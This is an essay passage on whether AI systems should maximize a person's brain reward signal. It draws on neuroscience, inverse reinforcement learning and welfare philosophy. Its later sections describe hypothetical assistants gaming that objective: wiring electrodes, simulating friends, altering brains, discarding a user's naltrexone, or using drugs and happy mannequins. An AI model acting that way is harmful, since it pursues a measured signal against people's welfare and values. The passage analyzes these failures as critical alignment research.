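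The reported F1 scores combine how many cases of bad play a decoder catches with how often it is right when it reports one. Decoders trained and tested on the same person's data scored 0.79, where guessing would score 0.50. When a person's data was not used in training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.54, about chance. Adding a fifth of the new person's data raised them only to between 0.52 and 0.57, so anyone who wanted a decoder for Ana would have to train it mostly on her data.

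Even a flawless decoder of this kind would measure how well the lander was flying, not how much the person enjoyed it. Participants described watching the lander and the bird as boring, which is direct evidence of how rewarding they found the experience, but the decoders were not trained to predict this. This study did not use the signal to train robots or game-playing programs, a step that *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) takes up.

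Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from a neurotechnology company, proposes using brain data to train large general-purpose models. Developers already train such models to give answers that people would rate highly. Donoso would add a term for brain activity, so that training maximizes the average of:

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β × (drift from the original model)

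Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the predicted rating. B is a number derived from activity in brain areas involved in valuation, such as the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The last term discourages the model from changing too much. Donoso cites research in which the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented the value of different kinds of goods on a common scale, which gives premise 1 some support.

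A model produces too many answers in training for a person to read them all in a scanner, so a second model would have to predict B for most of them. Donoso also acknowledges that brain data is noisy and varies between people, and that activity in a region is not enough to identify the mental process taking place. The ventral striatum, for instance, is involved in predicting rewards, making an effort, seeking novelty and confirming a rule, so a high B could reflect any of these.

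The instruments have limits too. EEG records from the cortex, and fNIRS only from its surface. If Byrnes is right that the main reward signal comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, the devices Ana could wear all day could not record from its source. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but she would have to lie still in a scanner.

Even with a better scanner, we would still need to decide what to check the decoder against. Ratings, the obvious choice, conflict with each other. People's reports of how happy they are during an activity match poorly with how happy they expected to be and with how happy they later remember being. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes a day at a theme park where queuing took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. If one decoder were trained on Ana's ratings in the queue and another on her ratings a week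 later, both could be highly accurate and still give different answers about whether she should go back.

### Reading faces

A camera is much cheaper than a scanner, and facial expressions have already helped to train a user interface. But people also smile to be polite or to hide embarrassment. Santaniello and colleagues object that some systems based on expressions or gestures require people to adjust their faces or movements deliberately. A deliberate smile is like pressing a button, and Ana can do it without feeling any pleasure. The experiment with the opioid blocker suggested that even spontaneous smiles may be an unreliable measure.

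Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018) describes a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, curses, turns red and looks at the floor. Any human observer would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. But the blush is only a physical reaction, and the observer has to assume that embarrassment is a sign of having failed to get something one wanted. The assumption is sensible, but an AI could easily apply it badly, for example by keeping Ana away from the choir to minimize her blushes.

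### What behavior leaves open

The same problem arises for everything Ana does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behavior, usually by assuming that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) asked how much an observer could infer without that assumption.

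They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same behavior. Suppose Ana can smoke or take a walk after her coffee, and she always smokes. Each row in this table fully explains her behavior.

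| Reward for smoking | Reward for walking | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Buying her cigarettes |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Hiding her cigarettes |
| 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |
| 1 | 3 | Takes the higher reward, unless coffee sets off a craving | Getting her out for a walk |

Watching Ana for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner, −p, that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. If Ana's true pair is p and R, then −p combined with −R gives (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is the same behavior in every situation. An assistant that inferred −R would do the worst thing it could. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, doubling all of Ana's rewards changes neither her behavior nor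 her preferences, so an assistant that made this mistake would still do the right thing.

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. This measure can't separate a reward function from its negative, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs to the program.

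It also favors absurd explanations. Any program that fully explains Ana's behavior must be able to generate that behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does. An explanation like the table's third row, in which Ana does whatever she does and nothing is rewarding to her, needs little beyond that shortest program. A realistic explanation needs much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price she would pay for something, and why this effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

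The point about absurd explanations is less certain than the point about signs. Mindermann and Armstrong give only an informal argument for their conjecture that realistic explanations are complex. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would already need to know the right explanation.

An obvious objection is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that people must therefore share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't learn from observation alone, such as that regret usually follows a mistake. With the right assumptions, inference can work well. They discuss earlier research in which a program successfully inferred simulated people's tastes in restaurants, even when a nearby doughnut shop could tempt them away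 from their long-term plans. The program considered only six planners, none of them anti-rational.

In practice, we can mostly ignore the possibility that Ana pursues whatever she likes least. The hard choice is between the first and last rows of the table, because sensible people who knew her well could disagree about whether she enjoys smoking or is giving in to a craving that keeps her from something better.

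### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Despite the name, Christiano considers the problem wide open.

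Such a table for Ana would include everything she would say if asked what she wanted, but it wouldn't show which entries are mistakes. An assistant that copied the table would do exactly what Ana would do, including buying the cigarettes. To do better than she would, it needs a theory of where she goes wrong, and more accurate prediction can't provide one. A model that treats her smoking as a mistake and a model that treats it as a preference can both predict every cigarette correctly.

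For simple tasks, a crude theory of human error is enough. If Ana is driving across town and misses her exit, everyone agrees she made a mistake. Christiano doubts that this approach would extend to designing a city or running a company, where nobody has a complete account of what a mistake is. He adds that if someone found a principled answer to what the human brain optimizes, it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people want from an AI.

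### Whether measuring the brain settles it

Both arguments assume that the observer sees only behavior. A perfect model of Ana's reward signal would contain more than behavior and could rule out some rows of the table. Suppose researchers found a circuit that responds to cigarettes. They couldn't tell from its firing rate whether the response stood for 1 or −1, but they could stimulate the circuit and see whether Ana became more likely to repeat what she had just done. Researchers tested dopamine's role in learning in much the same way, by using light to activate rats' dopamine neurons. In reinforcement learning, a signal that strengthens behavior like this is working as a reward, so the test on Ana could rule out the anti-rational Ana.

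The craving is harder to interpret from measurements. A recording might show that a cigarette after coffee produces a strong signal. One observer could attribute the signal to Ana's reward function and conclude that she wants the cigarette. Another could attribute it to her planner, as a fault that interferes with her walk. They could disagree about this even if they agreed about every neuron in her brain. In Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, the reward function is whatever she is really after, and the planner is everything that helps or hinders her in getting it, so neither term names a part of the brain.

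Their proof concerns only behavior, so it doesn't strictly apply to brain recordings. But they also compare their result to Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be without some further assumption. Hume's argument does apply to brain recordings, since even a complete description of Ana's neurons only describes what is.

Donoso values brain signals partly because some of them arise automatically, which makes them more objective than ratings. This is a good reason to trust them as a record of what is happening in the brain, but a weaker reason to treat them as a guide to what someone wants. Ana's craving is automatic too, while her wish to quit depends on her thinking about it.

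The developers could avoid the issue by claiming only that their model captures the signal that trains Ana's brain, and nothing about what she wants. Premise 2 would then be a claim about neuroscience and engineering that future instruments might make true. But they would still need a reason to think the signal tracks what is good for Ana or what she values, and they would have to defend that claim directly under premise 3.

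## Whether high reward is good for people or what they value

The first claim in premise 3, that high reward is good for Ana, depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have disputed since Plato.

### Three theories of welfare

Something contributes to Ana's welfare if it is good for her in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something that doesn't qualify, because it is valuable only for what it brings. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of what does qualify into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues for a broader taxonomy.

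According to *hedonism*, Ana's life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. According to *desire-satisfaction* theories, it goes better the more her desires come true, even if she never finds out. Many versions count only the desires she would have if she knew the facts, so she gains nothing by eating a mushroom she doesn't know is poisonous. According to *objective-list* theories, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for her whatever her attitude to them.

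Hedonism seems to support the proposal, since both add up a quantity over a lifetime, but this also gives them some of the same problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a soul choosing between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which has only very faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If more pleasure is always better, then a long enough oyster life is better than the human one. Many people would never choose the oyster's life, though some accept the conclusion.

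A discount factor would avoid this. With γ at 0.9 per year, a reward of r every year forever adds up to r/(1 − γ) = 10r, so a faint enough pleasure never outweighs the alternative, however long it lasts. But the same discounting cuts the weight of a reward forty years away to 1.5%, and an assistant that used it would put very little effort into Ana's old age.

Adding up rewards also ignores their order. Some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total. Suppose one life has rewards of 2, 4 and 6 in successive periods, and another has 6, 4 and 2. Without discounting, they tie at 12. With γ at 0.9 per period, the improving life scores 2 + 3.6 + 4.86 = 10.46 and the declining life scores 6 + 3.6 + 1.62 = 11.22, so the assistant would prefer the declining life.

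### What a high-reward life would contain

Butlin proposes a criterion that doesn't require choosing between the theories. A set of someone's values is a good alignment target only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from them would be good for that person. This standard is demanding because a measure could track welfare closely across all the lives people have actually led and still fail if the lives with the very highest scores were bad.

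Butlin's checklist consists of the goods that commonly appear in objective-list theories. Some are experiences, such as pleasure, happiness and the enjoyment of beauty. Others are social, such as friendship and virtue. The rest are *perfectionist* goods, which include knowledge, achievement, the development of one's abilities, and excellence in work or play. A hedonist can use the same list, since most of these things normally bring pleasure.

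Butlin then supposes that people get high social rewards only from real friendships and family relationships. If so, a high-reward life for Ana would involve plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. That life would be good in important ways, and Ana would presumably be happy. Perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing. If dinner with friends always scored higher than an evening of study, the assistant would have no reason to help Ana finish a difficult degree.

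Butlin's reply draws on research into *intrinsic motivation*, the tendency to learn, explore and play without any outside incentive. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others explain part of it by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. In that case, a high-reward life would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities. Butlin adds that if there are further rewards of this kind, such a life might also involve achievement and excellence.

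The reply helps, but a reward for progress differs from a reward for being good at something. Suppose Ana is learning a choral piece and makes 20 mistakes in the first rehearsal, then 12, 8 and 7, so she improves by 8, then 4, then 1. If progress rewards her, the assistant has a reason to switch her to a new piece or instrument whenever her improvement slows, and she could remain a beginner all her life. A well-designed puzzle game might give her even more reward, since it can offer years of steady progress at a skill that is useless outside the game. So the high-reward life would include learning, but not necessarily the knowledge and achievement that objective-list theorists have in mind.

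Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. One is that people may not have a single reward function, or any at all, which would undermine premise 1 as much as premise 3. Another follows from Barto's point that the nervous system computes reward internally. If the learner is only a part of Ana's brain, a device that stimulated the rest of her brain in the right way could give that part a high-reward life without food or friends.

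The remaining reason is that if pleasure simply is reward, any very pleasant life is highly rewarding, including one that consists entirely of simulated experience. Butlin notes that this doesn't follow if pleasure is only one kind of reward, because the simulated life might lack the others. It also doesn't follow if pleasure is an internal signal of reward and the rewards themselves are things like food and company. But the developers can't use this second reply, because they have chosen the signal as their target.

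Much therefore depends on Butlin's supposition that social reward requires real friends, which is doubtful if Byrnes is right about the brain. On his account, the steering subsystem has no concept of a friend and reacts to whatever the learned circuits predict from what Ana sees and hears. It would react the same way to an actor she always believed was a real friend.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to the brain, would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version in which the choice is for life, the user forgets having made it, and other people can have machines too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

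Nozick thought we would refuse, and that we would be right to. One of his reasons, quoted in *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism*, is that we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty. If a life in the machine is worse for the person who lives it, despite being more pleasant, then hedonism is false, and so is any other theory on which only mental states matter. The claim that high reward is good for Ana would also be false, because the machine could give her brain whatever input produced the highest signal.

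Most people do refuse. In Weijers's (2013) *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, about 84% of the 79 students given Nozick's scenario preferred reality. Philosophers gave similar answers in Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of the 1,642 who answered this question, 77% would not enter or leaned that way, and 13% would enter or leaned toward it, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

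These figures don't refute hedonism by themselves, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. Hedonists reply with other explanations.

Some people refuse the machine for reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a worry that it will break down or that their families need them. About a third of the students who chose reality in Weijers's study ignored one of the scenario's conditions. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality either ignored a condition or imagined features that weren't there, compared with 39% of other people.

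People may also prefer the life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. 87% chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% chose to stay even when it was the life of a multimillionaire in Monaco. If people cared mainly about reality, far more of them should have left for Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again attributes such choices partly to this *status quo bias* and partly to risk aversion.

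Only 24 students answered each version, so the 87% represents 21 people. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed scenario is also subject to the status quo bias it was designed to expose, because it makes the machine the status quo.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias from Nozick's thought experiment. In his scenario, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good. When students were asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original scenario. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 percentage points of the difference to removing irrelevant details from the original, 12 to choosing for a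 stranger, and another 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly. Status quo bias therefore explains part of the reaction to Nozick's machine, but probably not most of it.

Some of what looks like an attachment to reality may be an attachment to particular people. In an online survey described in the same slides, 42% of 140 Americans said they should accept a place in a machine. In another version, where all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of 101 people accepted. A hedonist could reply that staying in reality would also be lonelier and less pleasant in that version.

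Rowland's main objection is that Boris's machine is much more pleasant than his real life. Someone who thinks reality has some value, but less than a large amount of pleasure, would also send Boris to the machine. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson 2018) similarly treats these answers as judgments about trade-offs, which don't reveal whether what was given up has any value. So Rowland made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 then said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

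The survey did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would have to say, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a serious flaw. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no pleasure by living the real life, so even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should pick it, just in case. Rowland's result shows only that very few people are certain that reality is worthless, not that people value it much.

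That weaker result still counts against premise 3. Suppose a real life would bring Ana 1,000 units of reward and a simulated one 1,001. The assistant would choose the simulation, because nothing in its objective can outweigh the extra unit. The developers can justify that choice only if contact with reality has no value for her. The surveys support only the moderate view that a large gain in pleasure can be worth some loss of contact with reality.

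An assistant with this objective would also have little reason to build anything as elaborate as Nozick's machine, since a drug would be simpler. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced the machine. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world, which may be why they mind it less. K. Inglis described a machine that gives everyone a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated life at all. Only 5.3% of the participants, at a Chinese university, thought this a good future to aim for. Some of the rest may have been judging the morality of a whole world of such people rather than what is good for each of them. Still, Inglis's machine is the closest of these imaginary devices to what maximizing a reward signal would mean in practice.

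### How reward trains values that oppose it

The second claim in premise 3 is that reward is what Ana values. Even if the highest possible reward would be bad for her, she might want it anyway, and an assistant that respects what people want has some merit.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes two senses of "goal" that this claim conflates. A goal can be the state an agent tries to bring about, such as eating an ice cream, or the measure by which the agent registers success, such as the reward signal that the ice cream causes. Ana plainly pursues the ice cream, but it takes a further argument to show that she is really after the signal.

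In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes gives an everyday example of people refusing something that would give them high reward. Many people won't even try a highly addictive drug, because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would give the drug a high score, but they choose between plans before any reward arrives, using their value function, which gives taking the drug a low score.

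Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana has never taken the drug and that taking it has a value of −10 for her because she has seen what addiction does to other people. The reward from taking it would be 50, and the value of what follows would be 0. If she took it, her prediction error would be 50 + 0 − (−10) = 60. If her brain corrects the value by half the error, the value would rise to −10 + 30 = 20, and from then on she would want the drug. But as long as she refuses, the error never occurs and the value stays at −10. Her values can differ from her reward function indefinitely, because they lead her to avoid the experience that would change them.

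Some people go further and alter the reward itself. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, so people who take it get little or no reward from opioids. Disulfiram makes people ill if they drink alcohol, which adds a punishment instead of removing a reward. Byrnes describes people who take these medicines as essentially editing their reward function to agree with their value function. An assistant whose objective was Ana's reward signal could work against such a choice. If it could keep her supplied with opioids and expected this to raise her lifetime total reward, it would have a reason to get rid of her naltrexone.

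A defender of premise 3 can object that a value function estimates future reward, so a low value just predicts low future reward. Addiction often leads to illness, debt and withdrawal. Ana may have judged correctly that the drug would lower her total reward, just as she did that an unpleasant first rehearsal would raise it. In that case she and the assistant agree, and the example shows only that she considers long-term reward.

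The objection works for the drugs that people face in real life. To test whether Ana values reward itself, suppose the assistant can guarantee her a safe supply for life, with no illness, withdrawal or loss of effect, so that her total reward would be higher with the drug. If she avoided the drug only because she expected it to lower her total, she should now change her mind. I doubt many people would, but nobody can run the experiment, and the closest evidence is the very low support for Inglis's machine.

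### Reward as a trainer

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward shapes a learner but usually doesn't become the learner's goal, which would explain why people's values differ from reward. In Turner's example, someone eats pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". None of them is about reward, so the brain doesn't strengthen any thought about reward. A person who was thinking "this will really activate my reward circuitry" would strengthen that thought, and might gradually come to care about reward for its own sake.

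Turner argues that a process that favors high reward need not produce a learner that seeks high reward, because it favors everything that regularly accompanies reward just as strongly. In Ana's past, the rewards of company came with actual friends, so her training fits a desire for friends as well as it fits a desire for reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on genes.

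Some mathematical results guarantee that a learner will eventually maximize reward, but they assume that it takes full account of every option. Turner points out that if these results applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would travel across the world to get it, even without having tried it. Real learners don't explore everything, and they can anticipate some options and avoid them. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that a life of direct brain stimulation would stop them caring about dogs, and can refuse it for that reason.

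In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which strengthen whatever behavior led to reward without predicting the consequences of actions. People do predict consequences, at least for important decisions, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them. Byrnes's argument partly fills this gap because it concerns learners that plan. Such a learner judges plans with its value function, which may be wrong about situations unlike those it learned from.

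The other concession is that most people do care somewhat about how things feel. Turner thinks that most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over a pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. That seems right, but a similar choice seems much less plausible with friends. Ana could consistently want the pleasure of food and also want her friendships to be real. Reward would then summarize some of her values fairly well and others poorly.

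### Values that resist replacement

Quintin Pope goes further than Turner in the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* (2022). In Pope's account, a person's values are a collection of strategies that led to reward in particular circumstances. The brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so after enough pruning, most of the remaining circuits are ones that lead the person into situations where the brain uses them again. Direct stimulation of the reward system would make all of these circuits unnecessary, which would explain why people find the idea repellent even though it would give them far more reward than any of their values ever did.

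The account would also explain why people with similar innate rewards have such different values, since different strategies worked for them. It would explain, too, why values are harder to change later in life. Pope gives the example of someone who learned as a child not to steal and later encounters utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever brings about the most welfare. The older value can lead the person to reject the theory, apply it only to questions that don't involve theft, or adopt a version that includes a rule against stealing.

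This is a sketch, and Pope acknowledges that real brain circuits are far less distinct than it suggests. Other participants question whether circuits preserve themselves at all. One thinks people might value variety simply because it was useful to them, or because the brain finds new things rewarding. Another argues that even someone who wants only pleasure should avoid stimulation, because people lost in bliss can't protect themselves and so lose pleasure later. In reply, someone imagines an AI that administers the stimulation and makes sure it continues. The assistant in the proposal would be such an AI, so people would lose this reason for refusing but would probably still be reluctant.

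Another participant describes a less mechanical way for values to become independent of reward. People sometimes adopt a goal because it meets a need, such as approval, and then come to care about succeeding at it even when it no longer meets that need. They may choose such a life goal without expecting it to make them more satisfied than the alternatives. If Ana joined the choir because she was lonely and now wants it to sing well, she could reasonably give up some pleasant evenings to improve a performance that she will be too ill to attend.

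### Whether people seek reward and predict it badly

On the opposing view, people pursue reward but are not very good at it. To judge a plan, they imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems. Someone considering the experience machine pictures her family's grief, and this one image outweighs decades of bliss that she can't picture in detail. Better reasoning would bring her closer to maximizing reward, so her refusal is a mistake that a perfect model could correct.

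Matthew Silverstein takes a similar view of pleasure, arguing that the desire for it shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay out of the experience machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this requires people to pursue pleasure unconsciously even when they consciously choose less of it, and there is little direct evidence that they do. A weaker version is more plausible, since the thought of plugging in is unpleasant and people avoid unpleasant thoughts, as when they put off going to the dentist.

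People mispredict how they will feel, so the opposing view must be right about some choices. If Ana avoids parties because she wrongly expects to be bored, an assistant with a perfect model could help her by telling her so. But the view does not easily explain why people knowingly give up reward. A parent who dies to save a child, for example, is not mistaken about how much reward will follow. Defenders can reply that abandoning the child seems so terrible at that moment that it outweighs everything else. This is probably true, but it means that the parent acts on how bad abandoning the child seems now rather than on a forecast of future reward, an explanation Byrnes and Turner could also accept.

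The two sides may therefore predict the same behavior while disagreeing about what counts as a mistake. One way to tell whether a preference reflects an error or a value is to correct the person's beliefs and see whether the preference changes. Someone who learns that she would enjoy the party usually wants to go. Nozick's scenario guarantees that the machine will be more pleasant, but many people who accept the guarantee still refuse. Their reluctance seems more like a value than a bad forecast, though some of it is attachment to the status quo.

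### The theories that would support premise 3

Hedonism supports the welfare claim most directly, but only if the signal measures pleasure. Since wanting and liking can separate, and primary reward may differ from both, the developers would have to target liking and show that they had captured it. They would also have to accept that Inglis's machine offers Ana an excellent life. Some hedonists accept such conclusions, and the surveys don't prove them wrong.

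A desire-satisfaction theory supports the claim only for people who, when well informed, want reward more than anything else. The 13% of philosophers who would enter the experience machine may include a few such people. Most people want real friends and real achievements, so maximizing reward would frustrate some of their strongest desires. Even for the exceptions, reward is good because they want it. An assistant would therefore have to find out whether Ana is one of them, and it couldn't learn this from a model of her reward signal.

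On an objective-list theory, reward can at most accompany what is good. The two go together fairly reliably in ordinary life, where people get most of their rewards from food, company, rest and learning. If the assistant could only choose between ordinary evenings for Ana, picking the most rewarding one would usually be good for her. But Butlin's criterion concerns the highest-scoring lives available, and a capable assistant could offer her some that contain almost nothing on the list.

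The claim that people value high reward is weaker still. Reward may well explain how Ana came to have her values, but she need not value whatever produced them. If good marks at school first got her interested in music, it doesn't follow that she now sings for marks, or that she would be content with a certificate instead of a concert. She values reward only if she has come to care about reward itself, and Turner is probably right that most people care about it a little, and about many other things more.

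## How an AI could raise the signal without helping the person

Premise 4 requires the assistant to raise Ana's reward by means she could accept. Suppose that training has worked, so the assistant pursues the objective its developers chose, and that reward is a good guide to Ana's welfare in the life she leads now. Whether the premise holds then depends on which objective the developers chose, because "maximize Ana's reward" can describe three different ones.

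### Three objectives in one instruction

The *signal objective* is the reward signal that Ana's brain will produce, whatever has happened to her brain by then. The *perception objective* applies the reward function she has today to what she will see, hear and feel. The *world objective* restates today's function to score what is happening around her, whether or not she can tell.

Suppose the assistant is considering four plans for Ana's Saturday evening. It can invite her friend Marta, simulate a visit from a slightly more charming Marta that Ana will believe is real, leave Ana in an empty room with an electrode in her brain, or alter her brain so that she enjoys the empty room. The plans' scores below are invented.

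| Plan | Signal objective | Perception objective | World objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta visits | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A simulated Marta visits | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Electrode in an empty room | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Altering Ana to enjoy the empty room | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The simulation is a small experience machine. Ana's present reward function gives it 7 because it looks and sounds like an excellent visit, but nobody has come to see her. The electrode produces a signal of 10 regardless of her surroundings. The perception objective scores that plan at 0, because her present reward function gives an empty room 0. It scores the alteration at 0 for the same reason, even though the altered Ana would love the room.

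An assistant with the signal objective therefore picks the electrode or the alteration, one with the perception objective picks the simulation, and only one with the world objective favors Marta.

With a perfect model of Ana's signal, the developers can specify the signal objective directly. They can also get the perception objective by freezing the model as it is today and applying it to her future perceptions. But they can't get the world objective from it, because Ana's reward function responds the same way to a real friend and a convincing actor.

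To restate the function, the developers would have to decide which feature of the world Ana's reward for company is about. When Marta visits, a familiar face smiles at Ana, the face belongs to Marta, and Marta is fond of her. These have always occurred together, so Ana's past rewards fit all three equally well, and the developers have to judge which one matters to her. If they choose the face, a visit from an actor who looks like Marta scores 6. If they choose Marta's presence, her visits still score 6 after she has come to dislike Ana and hides it.

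### Driving a brain directly

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes how James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. Researchers quickly built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently to do so. Olds and Peter Milner published the discovery in 1954. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), rats in later experiments preferred the stimulation to food, to the point of starvation.

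In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) stimulated dopamine neurons in mice with light and found that the mice readily learned to press a lever for it. The mice did not slow down the way animals working for food do as they fill up. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, every third burst of light came with an electric shock to the feet. Some mice soon pressed the lever less, while others kept pressing it.

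The animals do take effort into account. In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues, 2020), rats spent almost all their time obtaining stimulation when it was strong and took little work, and less when it was weak or took more work. An assistant trying to keep Ana's signal high would make the stimulation strong and easy to get.

Researchers are still working out exactly which neurons produce the effect. A long-standing hypothesis was that the electrode excites fibers, which then excite dopamine neurons. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that a drug that prolongs dopamine's action increased rats' work for both electrical stimulation and light, but in different ways, which the hypothesis does not predict. They propose that two groups of neurons carry separate reward signals that meet further along. This makes Ana's signal harder to locate,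 but it doesn't protect her, because wherever the developers measure it, an electrode could in principle drive the neurons whose activity makes up the signal.

Olds thought his rats pressed the lever for pleasure. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* explains that later researchers concluded the brain stimulation may produce wanting without liking. Unlike rats, people can describe what they feel. Some heroin users reported intense euphoria, similar to heroin's, when surgeons stimulated their brains during operations reviewed in *Rewiring reward in addiction*.

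*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-documented human case of compulsive use, a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The current gave her erotic sensations, and she began to stimulate herself compulsively. During stimulation her left side became weak and partly numb, and her verbal abilities got worse.

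Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report's account of her life with the device. At the worst times she used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access to it, but soon demanded it back each time. In the last two years the report covers, she used it compulsively, had attacks of anxiety, and was almost completely inactive.

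One case doesn't show how common this would be, and nobody measured her total reward, so the anxiety may have canceled out much of what the current added. But she wanted both the stimulator and protection from it, and an assistant that maximized her signal would have granted her pleas for limits only if doing so raised the total. It could also have designed a better electrode that didn't cause anxiety or a sore finger.

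Stimulation can also change what a person wants, which is closer to the fourth plan. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric in her first weeks of brain stimulation and medication, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time, this narrowed into a persistent shopping addiction.

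### The dispute over rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness comes close to the signal objective, applied to all of humanity. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) argues that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. Hibbard wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would train simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then use what those machines had learned to reward more capable ones. He recognized that a machine that maximized average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

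Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thought the proposal would be fatal. In an email quoted in Hibbard's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he objected that such a machine could meet its goal with a drug he called "euphoride" or with quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He thought the machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people.

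Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind predicts long-term consequences. It would learn that happiness goes with a loving family, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with unhappiness. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

This describes Hibbard well, but a machine would not necessarily behave the same way, because he cares about his wife and the machine's objective is the expression of happiness. A machine that understands why families usually make people happy can also work out that a sufficiently good drug would make them look happier still, and knowing the usual causes of the signal gives it no reason to prefer them to the drug.

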